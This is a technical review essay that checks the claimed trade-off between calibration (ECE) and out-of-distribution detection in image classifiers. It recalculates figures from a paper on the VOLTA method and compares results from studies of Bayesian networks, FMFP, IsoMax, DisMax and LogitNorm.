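At an accuracy of 87.1%, the ECE would be at least 0.639, all of it from underconfidence, and the NLL would be at least 1.46. The table lists an ECE of 0.092 and an NLL of 0.430, so the experiment must have used some other logit, or a scale factor that the paper doesn't mention.

The usual choice is the negative hyperbolic distance, which Kasarla and colleagues multiply by 10 and *Skin Lesion Recognition with Class-Hierarchy Regularized Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2022) leaves unscaled. Ray and Srivastava normalise the features to length 1, which places every embedding at a hyperbolic radius of 2. If they used the unscaled distance, with ten prototypes spread evenly at the same radius, the highest possible confidence would be 0.776. The classifier would then be underconfident by at least 0.095 on average, about the ECE they report. With the squared hyperbolic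 distance, the maximum would be 0.9999, and the classifier could be overconfident or underconfident (own calculation).

This shows that an ECE of about 0.09 from a hyperbolic classifier could easily come from underconfidence, whereas the claim requires overconfidence. It does not establish which logit the code contains.

### Is the trade-off forced?

Even if the hyperbolic classifier were overconfident, temperature scaling could recalibrate it without affecting its OOD detection. Its OOD score is the inverse of the gap between the top two logits. Temperature scaling divides every gap by the same positive constant, so the ranking of inputs would not change and the AUROC would stay at 0.861. Ray and Srivastava had 10,000 validation images available to fit a temperature, but they applied temperature scaling only to VOLTA and the temperature-scaling baseline.

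How far the ECE would fall is unknown. A single temperature removes most of the error if the classifier is overconfident, or underconfident, by a similar amount on all images, but it helps less if the classifier is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

The Mahalanobis score is an even simpler case because it doesn't change the classifier's probabilities. The ECE of 0.045 in its row measures the calibration of the small convolutional network's ordinary softmax. The same is true of the ECEs in the energy and split conformal rows, since all three methods start from the same kind of trained network. The probabilities should therefore be the same in all three rows, yet the ECEs are 0.045, 0.041 and 0.035, so differences of 0.01 in this table mean little. The AUROCs in these rows range from 0.780 to 0.856 because each row uses a different OOD score.

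To get both properties, someone could take one such network, detect OOD inputs with the Mahalanobis score and read the probabilities after temperature scaling. According to the table, this would give an AUROC of about 0.856 and an ECE of about 0.027. Ray's *Don't Collapse Your Features*, by contrast, leaves ECE blank for the Mahalanobis, energy and nearest-neighbour scores because they don't modify the classifier. By that rule, the Mahalanobis row could not count as evidence for the trade-off.

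### VOLTA's advantages

VOLTA has the lowest ECE in the table and a middling AUROC, but these results may not show the favourable side of the reported trade-off. VOLTA was the only method with both temperature scaling and a feature extractor trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. The baselines learned their features from 40,000 small images.

Some of VOLTA's lead in ECE may come from its pretrained features. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data, are consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. This finding applies only loosely to VOLTA, because a frozen ResNet-18 is a much more modest starting point.

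Detection also depends on the features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared many OOD scores on several kinds of network and concluded that the learned feature space largely determines how well detection works. In Ray's two papers, the Mahalanobis score separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.856 on the small convolutional network but only 0.575 on the ResNet-18, even though the OOD set for the ResNet-18 excludes the CIFAR-100 classes most easily confused with CIFAR-10. Either the features explain this difference or one of the papers contains an error.

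A fair test would give every method the same features and temperature scaling. The published comparison does not separate the effects of VOLTA's prototypes, pretraining and calibration step on its results.

### Numbers that do not fit together

Ray and Srivastava compared each baseline with VOLTA using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. They report a non-significant p-value of 0.061 for the hyperbolic classifier's ECE. But the table lists an ECE of 0.092 ± 0.011 for the hyperbolic classifier and 0.010 ± 0.003 for VOLTA, and with three runs each, those figures give a p-value of about 0.004. A p-value of 0.061 would require the hyperbolic classifier's standard deviation to be more than three times as large (own arithmetic).

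According to the text, the two methods also don't differ significantly in AUROC, but the table's values of 0.861 ± 0.008 and 0.802 ± 0.008 should give a p-value just under 0.001. Going by the table, the hyperbolic classifier is better at detection than VOLTA but worse calibrated. If the p-values in the text are right, the benchmark establishes neither difference, even though this classifier is the best example of the trade-off.

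The reported AUROC and FPR95 values are also hard to reconcile. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted. If that curve is concave, the area is at least (1.95 − FPR95)/2. For the hyperbolic classifier, this minimum is 0.873, but the reported AUROC is 0.861. All ten rows fall below their minimums, by 0.011 to 0.040. Real curves aren't always concave, but it would be odd for ten such different detectors to all depart from concavity where these values require it.

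The abstract gives the baselines' ECEs as 0.044 to 0.102, but those in the table range from 0.0185 to 0.0935. The paper may mix results from different versions of the experiments. This mismatch makes conclusions that depend on small differences in the table unreliable.

### The ablation

Ray and Srivastava also retrained VOLTA on CIFAR-10 with one part removed at a time. The full model in this experiment has an ECE of 0.0244 and an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.0100 and 0.802 in the main table. The paper describes this model as the simplified VOLTA in one section and as including four additional loss terms in another. Removing those terms made no significant difference, hence the paper's subtitle, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Auxiliary Losses for Calibrated Deep Learning*.

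Removing "adaptive temperature" from VOLTA improved ECE from 0.0244 to 0.0072, while AUROC fell from 0.833 to 0.820, a drop that is not significant (p = 0.197). Ray and Srivastava conclude from this apparent trade-off within a single method that temperature scaling worsens calibration somewhat but improves separation. Their explanation cannot be right. They describe the variant as VOLTA without the temperature adjustment after training, but that adjustment has no effect on AUROC because the OOD score uses its own fixed temperature of 0.1.

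The adjustment should not have raised NLL from 0.391 to 0.411 either. It uses the temperature with the lowest NLL on the validation images, and the options include one that leaves the probabilities unchanged. Elsewhere the paper defines the same variant differently, with τ fixed at 1 during training. In that case the two models learned different embeddings, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of temperature scaling after training.

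Another variant removes temperature, so its logits are plain cosine similarities. Its reported ECE is 0.0385, which Ray and Srivastava attribute to logits growing too large and causing overconfidence. But cosines lie between −1 and 1. With ten classes, the confidence could never exceed 0.451, and at the reported accuracy of 85.9% the ECE would be at least 0.408, from underconfidence (own arithmetic).

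The most useful result comes from the shallow encoder, which has one layer fewer. ECE rose from 0.0244 to 0.0324 and NLL from 0.411 to 0.471, while AUROC stayed at 0.833. Calibration got worse without any gain in separation, as one would expect if the two were largely independent.

### The theorems in the appendix

The appendix does not prove a trade-off. Its theorems state that the same classifier has both good calibration and good detection, which would make a fundamental conflict between them surprising, but the proofs don't establish either property.

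The calibration theorem states that the best temperature makes a prototype classifier perfectly calibrated if the gaps between the true class's cosine similarity and those of the other classes are independent and have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution around a positive average. The proof relies on the fact that minimising NLL calibrates a well-specified model, one that can represent the true probabilities, but these assumptions don't guarantee that the classifier is well specified.

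Suppose there are two classes and the gap is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.6. The classifier is wrong when the gap is negative, so its accuracy is 75%. Right and wrong answers are equally common among images whose gap has a size below 0.2, and every answer is right above that. Perfect calibration would therefore require a confidence of exactly 0.5 below 0.2 and 1 above it. The softmax can't produce this jump at any temperature, because its confidence rises smoothly with the size of the gap.

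The separation theorem says that OOD inputs have higher average uncertainty than ID inputs, with AUROC approaching 1 under ideal conditions. It makes these assumptions:

- Each prototype points in the direction of its class's average embedding.
- Nearly all ID embeddings have a cosine similarity above some level to their own prototype.
- No OOD embedding comes closer than a fixed margin to any prototype.

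The last assumption contains most of what a theorem about detection ought to prove, and near-OOD images often violate it.

The conclusion can be false even if these assumptions hold, because VOLTA's score is MSP, which depends on the differences between similarities. Suppose ten prototypes are at right angles to each other. An OOD embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to one prototype and 0 to the rest. At VOLTA's temperature of 0.1, its MSP is 0.943. An ID embedding has a similarity of 0.75 to its own prototype, 0.55 to one other and −0.07 to each of the remaining eight. It is closer to its nearest prototype than the OOD embedding is, but its MSP is only 0.879. If all ID and OOD embeddings followed these two patterns, and the ID embeddings' second-closest prototype varied evenly among the other classes, the assumptions would hold and AUROC would be 0 (own example).

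A third theorem concerns confident mistakes, and so bears directly on overconfidence. It states that every misclassified input has an uncertainty above some positive constant, which would allow a threshold to reject all errors. The supporting proof contains a sign error. If Δ is the amount by which the wrong class's similarity exceeds the true class's, the correct lower bound on the uncertainty is

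$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/\tau}}$$

The paper prints 1 minus this expression. For Δ = 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the printed bound is 0.993 and the correct one is 0.007. The theory therefore allows wrong answers with more than 99% confidence.

### What the observation still supports

If the table is accurate, one hyperbolic classifier has the best AUROC of its group but an ECE about nine times VOLTA's. Anyone who chose it for its AUROC and relied on its probabilities without checking them would have made a mistake. That is a good reason for OOD studies to report calibration, which most studies of hyperbolic classifiers have not done.

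The reported result is not evidence of a fundamental trade-off, since Ray and Srivastava never tried temperature scaling, the obvious repair. They could test their claim with the networks they already have by reporting the hyperbolic classifier's average confidence next to its accuracy, fitting a temperature on the validation images, and measuring ECE again. The claim would gain support if the average confidence were well above 0.871 and ECE stayed large after scaling.

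## Whether other methods show the same trade-off

Improving OOD detection in other kinds of classifier often makes something else worse, usually the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence on ECE is mixed. Two studies also describe training for OOD detection as making ID predictions underconfident, the opposite of what Ray and Srivastava claim.

People who call a good OOD detector "poorly calibrated" may mean any of three things:

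- **Miscalibration on ID inputs.** Confidence doesn't match accuracy on ordinary test images, which ECE measures. The trade-off reported in *VOLTA* is of this kind.
- **Miscalibration under shift.** Confidence doesn't match accuracy on images of known classes that are blurred, noisy or otherwise altered.
- **Poor misclassification detection.** The score fails to rank right answers above wrong ones. This concerns only the order of the scores, which need not be probabilities.

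A classifier can have one of these faults without the others. Suppose half the test images are easy and half are hard, and a classifier gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right. If its confidence is 0.95 on the easy images and 0.55 on the hard ones, its ECE is zero, and confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77. If its confidence is 0.75 on every image, its ECE is still zero, but the AUROC drops to 0.5, which is no better than guessing (own example).

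### ECE and OOD detection

A direct test of whether the two move together comes from Bayesian learning, where training produces a distribution over the network's weights instead of a single set. The network's probabilities are averages over several sets of weights drawn from that distribution. Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, trained WideResNets on CIFAR-100 and used Tiny ImageNet as OOD data. (The lead author is not the Huang of *h-calibration*.)

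They measured OOD detection by how much the confidences of ID and OOD images overlap. If $f_{\text{ID}}$ and $f_{\text{OOD}}$ are the two distributions of confidence q, the detection probability is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1\bigl|f_{\text{ID}}(q)-f_{\text{OOD}}(q)\bigr|\,dq\right)$$

This is the share of images that the best possible rule based on confidence would sort correctly if half of them were OOD. It is 0.5 when the confidence distributions of ID and OOD images are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Unlike AUROC, it doesn't depend on which group has higher confidence, so it would also be 1 if every OOD image had a higher confidence than every ID image.

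Huang and colleagues found no fixed relationship between calibration and OOD detection. Replacing the ordinary network with a Bayesian one improved both ECE and OOD detection. Adding a penalty on calibration error to the training loss then halved the ECE of the Bayesian network and cut that of the ordinary one by more than 20%, but did not help OOD detection. As they increased the weight of the penalty, ECE kept falling while the detection probability did not reliably rise, most visibly in the Bayesian network.

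#### Training on outliers

Huang and colleagues also tried to improve OOD detection directly. They fine-tuned each network on 6,000 extra images from Tiny ImageNet, with a loss term that rewards spreading the probability evenly over all classes. The detection probability rose to nearly 1, but the OOD test images also came from Tiny ImageNet, so this result doesn't show how well the method would detect other OOD inputs.

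This training can harm calibration, but according to Huang and colleagues it does so by making the network excessively conservative. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose some kind of image is equally common in the ID data and in the extra data, and the network could classify every ID image of this kind correctly. If the extra term is averaged over the 100 classes and has a weight of 0.5, the total loss is lowest at a confidence of

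$$\frac{1+0.5/100}{1+0.5} = 0.67$$

The network would classify all of these ID images correctly, but with a confidence of only 67%. If the extra term is summed over the classes, as in the printed formula, the highest possible confidence is 3% (own derivation). The same mechanism should improve OOD detection and make ID predictions less confident.

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, still describes the ID and OOD objectives as conflicting. The proposed remedy is to abstain on inputs where calibration is likely to be poor. In the 2024 experiments, abstaining improved every measure only when the network rejected about half of the ID images.

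#### Networks with lower ECE

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports both ECE and OOD detection results on the same kinds of network. It compares ordinary training with two methods designed to separate right answers from wrong ones. CRL trains the network's confidence in each training image to reflect how often it has classified that image correctly so far. FMFP looks for a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss.

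FMFP combines two existing techniques. Before each update, sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights θ a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss L fastest, and then uses the gradient at that point:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\,\nabla L\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}\right)$$

Here α is the learning rate. Stochastic weight averaging then averages the weights from different points late in training.

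The table gives ECE and the AUROC of MSP as an OOD score, averaged over six far-OOD datasets. All values are percentages.

| ID dataset and network | ECE, ordinary | ECE, CRL | ECE, FMFP | OOD AUROC, ordinary | OOD AUROC, CRL | OOD AUROC, FMFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 3.83 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 89.85 | 91.21 | 93.83 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.50 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 92.32 | 93.67 | 96.22 |
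| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 2.76 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 91.55 | 92.37 | 94.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 14.98 | 10.13 | 2.30 | 74.21 | 72.72 | 72.92 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 7.10 | 3.54 | 5.84 | 77.96 | 76.81 | 81.54 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 8.00 | 4.76 | 2.10 | 76.79 | 76.41 | 71.30 |

Both methods lower ECE in every row. On CIFAR-10, OOD detection also improves in every comparison, which suggests that the trade-off isn't fundamental. On CIFAR-100, OOD detection gets worse in five of the six comparisons. The largest drop in OOD detection, from 76.79% to 71.30% for the DenseNet, comes with a large improvement in ECE, from 8.00% to 2.10%. From the CIFAR-100 results alone, it would be reasonable to conclude that calibration and OOD detection conflict.

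The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) reports that deterministic methods such as SNGP, a distance-aware classifier, are strong at OOD detection, but cites benchmarks in which their ECE may be substantially higher than that of ensembles or MC dropout. This second-hand evidence agrees with the reported trade-off, although ensembles and MC dropout are often good at detection too. In Ray's second benchmark, for example, an ensemble had the best AUROC and a low ECE.

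### Right and wrong answers under shift

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues), the study most often associated with poor calibration of distance-based methods, defines calibration as how well uncertainty tracks the network's performance. It measures this mainly by the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, so its results are about misclassification detection on shifted images. It does not measure ECE because ECE needs a probability, and most of these methods produce a distance or a density.

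Postels and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on test images corrupted in 15 ways, such as with noise or motion blur, at five levels of severity. Besides DUQ and SNGP, they tested several methods that fit Gaussians to the embeddings and use the density at a test embedding as the score. Of these, DDU uses spectral normalisation, MIR trains the network to reconstruct its input, and DCU uses contrastive pretraining.

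The table shows AUROC for distinguishing right from wrong answers on corrupted images, next to AUROC for OOD detection. DUQ has no CIFAR-100 results because its training did not converge.

| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10: right vs wrong | OOD: SVHN | OOD: CIFAR-100 | Trained on CIFAR-100: right vs wrong | OOD: SVHN | OOD: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | – | – | 0.762 | – | – |
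| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.735 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.824 | 0.741 | 0.756 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.788 | 0.795 | 0.686 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.750 | 0.978 | 0.755 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.726 | 0.809 | 0.663 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.843 | 0.766 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.635 | 0.809 | 0.764 |

DCU's results fit the trade-off. It is the best detector of SVHN images by a wide margin, but it separates correct from incorrect answers less well than MC dropout, ensembles and SNGP. On CIFAR-100, it does slightly worse than the plain softmax entropy of an ordinary network. The contrast is stronger for DDU on CIFAR-100, where it is the best at detecting CIFAR-10 images and the worst at detecting mistakes.

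But the other rows don't follow this pattern. On CIFAR-10, DDU is the worst on every measure, DUQ is weak on all three, and SNGP is good on all three. With the two OOD columns averaged for each method, the rank correlation between OOD detection and the separation of right from wrong answers is 0.43 for the seven methods trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 for the six trained on CIFAR-100 (own arithmetic). A general trade-off would make these correlations negative, though there are too few methods to rule out a modest trade-off.

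The problem is more serious in street scenes. Postels and colleagues also trained networks to label every pixel of images from a driving simulator, then lowered the sun and added rain in the simulation. DDU separated correctly labelled pixels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.467, below chance, compared with 0.854 for the ordinary softmax and 0.853 for SNGP. SNGP only matches the softmax on these scenes, although they describe it as the only deterministic method that consistently beats the softmax.

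They attribute the difference to where each method gets its uncertainty. SNGP computes it from the predicted class probabilities, whereas DDU, MIR and DCU compute it from the position of the embedding, which contains much information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. The test should even favour the embedding-based methods somewhat, because heavily corrupted images are both less familiar and more often misclassified.

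It is still unknown whether good OOD detectors are miscalibrated under shift in the strict sense, with confidence above or below accuracy. We can't tell from this study because it has no probabilities, and Zhu and colleagues also evaluate corrupted images by how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Misclassification detection on ordinary images

Zhu and colleagues found a clearer conflict on unaltered test images. They tested whether ten popular methods, some meant to improve calibration and others OOD detection, helped to detect the network's own mistakes. In 59 of 60 comparisons (own count) across three architectures and two datasets, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was lower than with MSP on an ordinary network. Some of these losses are negligible, but many are large.

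This table gives the AUROCs, in per cent, of four methods designed for OOD detection, both for detecting the ResNet-110's mistakes and for detecting OOD inputs. One of the methods, LogitNorm, normalises the logits during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, mistakes | CIFAR-10, OOD | CIFAR-100, mistakes | CIFAR-100, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.13 | 89.85 | 84.91 | 74.21 |
| ODIN | 79.45 | 91.09 | 68.95 | 76.55 |
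| Energy | 84.72 | 91.15 | 76.80 | 76.43 |
| Largest logit | 85.00 | 91.13 | 77.73 | 76.61 |
| LogitNorm | 88.82 | 94.29 | 79.56 | 82.50 |

All four methods improve OOD detection but make mistakes harder to detect. With energy on CIFAR-100, OOD detection improves by 2.2 points and mistake detection worsens by 8.1. The pattern also holds for the other two architectures, so it is fairly robust.

ODIN, energy and the largest logit only compute scores from an already trained network, so its ECE doesn't change and MSP can still be used to detect mistakes. LogitNorm, however, changes the network. Zhu and colleagues observe that OOD methods tend to make correct predictions underconfident, which brings their confidence closer to that of wrong predictions. This agrees with the effect of training on outliers.

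#### Why better calibration doesn't help

Calibration methods also often fail to improve the detection of mistakes. Focal loss, which gives less weight to training images that the network already classifies confidently, reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 14.98% to 5.66%, but it also lowered the AUROC for detecting mistakes from 84.91% to 84.63%. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the other classes, lowered the AUROC much more, from 90.13% to 81.41% on CIFAR-10.

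Zhu and colleagues explain this by splitting a classifier's excess loss into two parts. Calibration loss measures the gap between stated confidence and the accuracy of predictions with that confidence. Grouping loss arises when images with different true chances of being classified correctly receive the same confidence. Giving both easy and hard images a confidence of 0.75, as in the earlier example, removes the calibration loss but leaves a large grouping loss. Methods that lower confidence on all images can have a similar effect, because they erase differences in confidence between easy and hard images.

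The result depends a little on the measure. Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images and their labels, lowered AUROC in all six settings, but in five of them it improved FPR95, which is computed here on right and wrong answers.

Temperature scaling has little effect on misclassification detection. Even when the temperature was fitted on the test set itself, the AUROC rose by at most 0.24 points. When it was fitted on held-out images, the AUROC fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points. This supports the earlier observation that temperature changes the order of MSP scores only slightly, and it means that the usual method for reducing ECE does not fix poor misclassification detection.

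### An input close to two prototypes

Distance-based scores are particularly likely to miss mistakes, because a familiar image can still be ambiguous. Imagine embeddings on a line, with the prototype for leopards at 0 and the one for tigers at 2. The two classes are equally common, and each follows a Gaussian with a variance of 1. Compare three inputs (own arithmetic):

| Input | Position | Distance to nearest prototype | Probability of the likelier class |
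|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| B | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.993 |
| C | −6 | 6 | 0.999999 |

Image A could equally well be a leopard or a tiger. It lies closest to a prototype, so a distance-based detector gives it the best score, although the classifier will be wrong half the time. Image B is a slightly unusual leopard that the classifier almost always gets right, yet the detector rates it more likely than A to be out-of-distribution. The distance score ranks A first, B second and C last, and the class probability ranks them in the reverse order.

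Using density instead of distance doesn't help. The two Gaussians together give an embedding at A about 3.7 times the density of one at B. The problem remains even if the network represents both classes perfectly, because the score sums or maximises over the classes and doesn't measure how they compare.

Like the embedding at −10 in the earlier Euclidean example, C has a class probability of nearly 1, and only its distance shows that the input is unfamiliar.

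Zhu and colleagues state the two goals as decision rules. The best rule for catching likely mistakes is to reject an input when the true probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalty for rejecting. The best rule for catching OOD inputs compares an input's likelihood under the ID and OOD distributions. The first rule rejects A, and the second rejects C if OOD inputs are common enough in that region.

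The rules can agree when classes are far apart. With prototypes at 0 and 8, an input at 4 is both ambiguous and unfamiliar, so either score would flag it. This is why MSP works tolerably for both purposes. Widely spaced prototypes should therefore reduce the conflict if misclassified images land between them. If those images land on the wrong prototype, as they would if test images collapsed completely, neither score detects the mistake.

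Hyperbolic prototype classifiers have the same weakness. In the idealised CIFAR-100 layout, an image halfway between two sibling prototypes is at distance 1 from each and has an MSP of about 0.5. An image at distance 1.2 from its own prototype, on the side away from the sibling, has an MSP of almost exactly 1 at γ = 10. The distance score still ranks the ambiguous image as more familiar, because it is closer to its nearest prototype (own calculation).

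Comparing a test image with its neighbours by class doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Trust Score, which measures how much a classifier agrees with a nearest-neighbour classifier, detected mistakes on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 87.87%, while MSP reached 91.18% on the same VGG-16 network. On CIFAR-100, Trust Score reached 84.41% and MSP 85.85%. Zhu and colleagues took these figures from an earlier paper.

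### When several measures improve together

With FMFP, a network can improve on all three measures at once. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's AUROC for mistakes rose from 90.13% to 94.07%, its OOD AUROC rose from 89.85% to 93.83%, and its ECE fell from 3.83% to 0.45%. Accuracy barely changed, from 94.30% to 94.36%.

Zhu and colleagues expected this because a prediction that stays the same when the weights change slightly should have a larger margin over the other classes. If wrong answers have smaller margins, their confidence should fall more. Zhu and colleagues also found that late in ordinary training, accuracy kept rising while the ability to detect mistakes declined. FMFP largely prevented this decline. The decline fits the idea that long training raises confidence in wrong answers to the same high level as in right ones, although it doesn't show that neural collapse is the cause.

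The results on CIFAR-100 are again different. The ResNet's AUROC for mistakes improved from 84.91% to 87.38%, while OOD detection with MSP got slightly worse. Across the four OOD methods, CRL and FMFP, one kind of detection improved and the other got worse in 17 of the 18 comparisons (own count). The exception is FMFP on the WideResNet, which improved both.

One possible reason is the higher error rate on CIFAR-100. If a is the accuracy, the AUROC for OOD detection is a weighted average:

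$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{OOD}} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{right vs OOD}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong vs OOD}}$$

Detecting mistakes requires low confidence on misclassified ID images, which makes them look like OOD images and lowers the second term. If every correctly classified image scores above every OOD image, and every misclassified one scores below, the network separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but its AUROC for OOD detection equals its accuracy. That would be about 94% for the CIFAR-10 network and 76% for the CIFAR-100 network (own derivation). Zhu and colleagues report only the combined AUROC, so we can't confirm from their tables that this caused the difference.

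Much of the conflict also depends on using MSP for both tasks. When energy was the OOD score, the FMFP networks trained on CIFAR-100 had an OOD AUROC of 80.22% for the ResNet, 88.46% for the WideResNet and 79.81% for the DenseNet. All three values are higher than those of MSP on the ordinary networks, and the ResNet and WideResNet values are also higher than those of energy on the ordinary networks. The FMFP networks also have lower ECE than the ordinary networks and detect mistakes better when both use MSP.

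## Using one quantity for confidence and another for detection

A system can avoid much of the conflict between calibration and OOD detection by computing its probabilities and its OOD score separately. It fits a temperature T on held-out ID images and uses T only for the probabilities. For detection, it uses a score that doesn't depend on T, such as the distance to the nearest prototype. The probabilities and the score come from the same embedding, so the extra computation is negligible.

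### A worked example

Suppose a two-class classifier has prototypes at 0 and 4 on a line and a scale factor γ of 2, so that each logit is −2 times the distance to that class's prototype. A hundred held-out ID images land on or between the prototypes. Three equally common kinds of OOD image land at −3, 0.5 and 2. The positions and accuracies are invented, and the other values follow from them.

| Images | Distance to nearest prototype | Accuracy | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 2.82 |
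|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ID | 0 | 0.95 | 0.9997 | 0.945 |
| 40 ID | 1 | 0.80 | 0.982 | 0.805 |
| 20 ID | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.881 | 0.670 |
| OOD at −3 | 3 | – | 0.9997 | 0.945 |
| OOD at 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.998 | 0.894 |
| OOD at 2 | 2 | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Before calibration, the average confidence on ID images is 96.9%, but the accuracy is 83%. The ECE is 13.9%, all of it from overconfidence. A temperature of 2.82 minimizes the NLL and reduces the ECE to 0.8%. Calibration doesn't change the distances, so their AUROC stays at 0.80.

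MSP has an AUROC of only 0.53 in this example, mainly because the image at −3 gets the same confidence as an ID image exactly on a prototype. Calibration doesn't help with that image, because it lowers both confidences to 0.945.

With more than two classes, changing T can also reorder the MSP scores. A system can still use MSP for detection if it keeps the original logits and computes MSP at a separate, fixed temperature, as VOLTA does.

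### IsoMax and DisMax

*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) introduced IsoMax, a loss for training distance-based classifiers. Its logits are the negative unsquared Euclidean distances to learned prototypes, multiplied by a scale factor of 10 during training. The network drops this factor at test time, which leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the probabilities nearly uniform. For an image that is 0.5 closer to its own class's prototype than to each of nine others, the confidence is 0.943 with the factor and 0.155 without it (own arithmetic).

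IsoMax is therefore underconfident by design, and Macêdo and colleagues say they are not trying to produce calibrated probabilities. Their OOD score is the negative entropy of the flattened probabilities. When the probabilities are nearly uniform, the entropy is roughly ln K minus half the variance of the logits (own derivation), so the score measures how much the distances to the K prototypes differ.

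For networks trained on SVHN, detection improved as the training factor rose from 1 to 3 to 10. Training with a factor of 1 and changing the temperature afterwards worked less well, because the factor used in training affects the weights of the whole network. Keeping the factor of 10 at test time removed the additional gain. The entropy score depends on temperature, so a system that uses it needs one temperature for detection and another for its probabilities.

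Macêdo, Zanchettin and Ludermir (2022), in *Distinction Maximization Loss*, added the missing calibration step. They compared an ordinary softmax classifier with two successors of IsoMax and fitted a temperature to each in the same way:

- IsoMax+ normalises embeddings and prototypes to length 1 and multiplies the distances by a learned scale. Its OOD score is the distance to the nearest prototype.
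- DisMax adds the average distance to all prototypes to each individual distance. This addition cancels in the softmax but contributes to the OOD score, which is the largest logit plus the average logit minus the entropy. The DisMax networks below also trained on images assembled from patches of four others, with a target probability of a quarter for each patch's class.

The table shows results for CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data. All values are percentages.

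| Network | ECE, softmax | ECE, IsoMax+ | ECE, DisMax | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, IsoMax+ | AUROC, DisMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 1.55 | 1.08 | 1.54 | 71.8 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 2.68 | 1.90 | 1.16 | 79.0 | 89.7 | 97.6 |
| WideResNet | 2.72 | 1.88 | 1.43 | 81.7 | 94.2 | 99.4 |

IsoMax+ is the closest published match to the remedy. It computes probabilities from calibrated distances and its OOD score from the distance to the nearest prototype. It has lower ECE and much higher AUROC than the softmax on all three networks. On CIFAR-10, its ECE is the same or slightly lower, and its AUROC is 4 to 5 points higher. These results are direct evidence against the claim that good separation requires poor calibration.

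The IsoMax experiments used resized Tiny ImageNet images. If these experiments did too, traces of the resizing may have made the images easier to detect. But IsoMax+ also helped with SVHN, lowering the ResNet's FPR95 from 82.9% to 56.4%. Macêdo and colleagues also seem to have fitted the temperature on the same ID images they used to measure ECE. That would make all the ECEs slightly too low, though a single parameter can't overfit thousands of images by much.

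Near-OOD detection remained poor. With CIFAR-10 as OOD, IsoMax+ had an FPR95 of 81% to 83%, compared with 78% to 82% for the softmax. For DisMax, Macêdo and colleagues used MSP on near-OOD data and the composite score on far-OOD data, and list the need for two scores as a limitation. Someone deploying the classifier wouldn't know in advance which kind of OOD input to expect. The patchwork images lowered the ResNet's FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet from 48.3% to 14.6% but raised it on SVHN from 31.7% to 51.5%.

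### LogitNorm

LogitNorm applies a similar idea to ordinary classifiers. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, introduced it to stop cross-entropy training from making the logits ever larger. LogitNorm divides the logit vector z by its own length before computing the loss:

$$L = -\log\frac{\exp\bigl(z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)\bigr)}{\sum_k\exp\bigl(z_k/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)\bigr)}$$

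Here y is the true class, and τ is a constant set to 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The network can lower this loss only by changing the direction of its logits. At test time, it uses the logits without normalisation.

The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling, and the AUROC of MSP averaged over six far-OOD datasets. All values are percentages.

| ID dataset | Training | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after |
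|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 91.55 | 3.20 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | LogitNorm | 96.91 | 66.95 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 75.10 | 11.69 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | LogitNorm | 85.73 | 70.45 | 1.67 |

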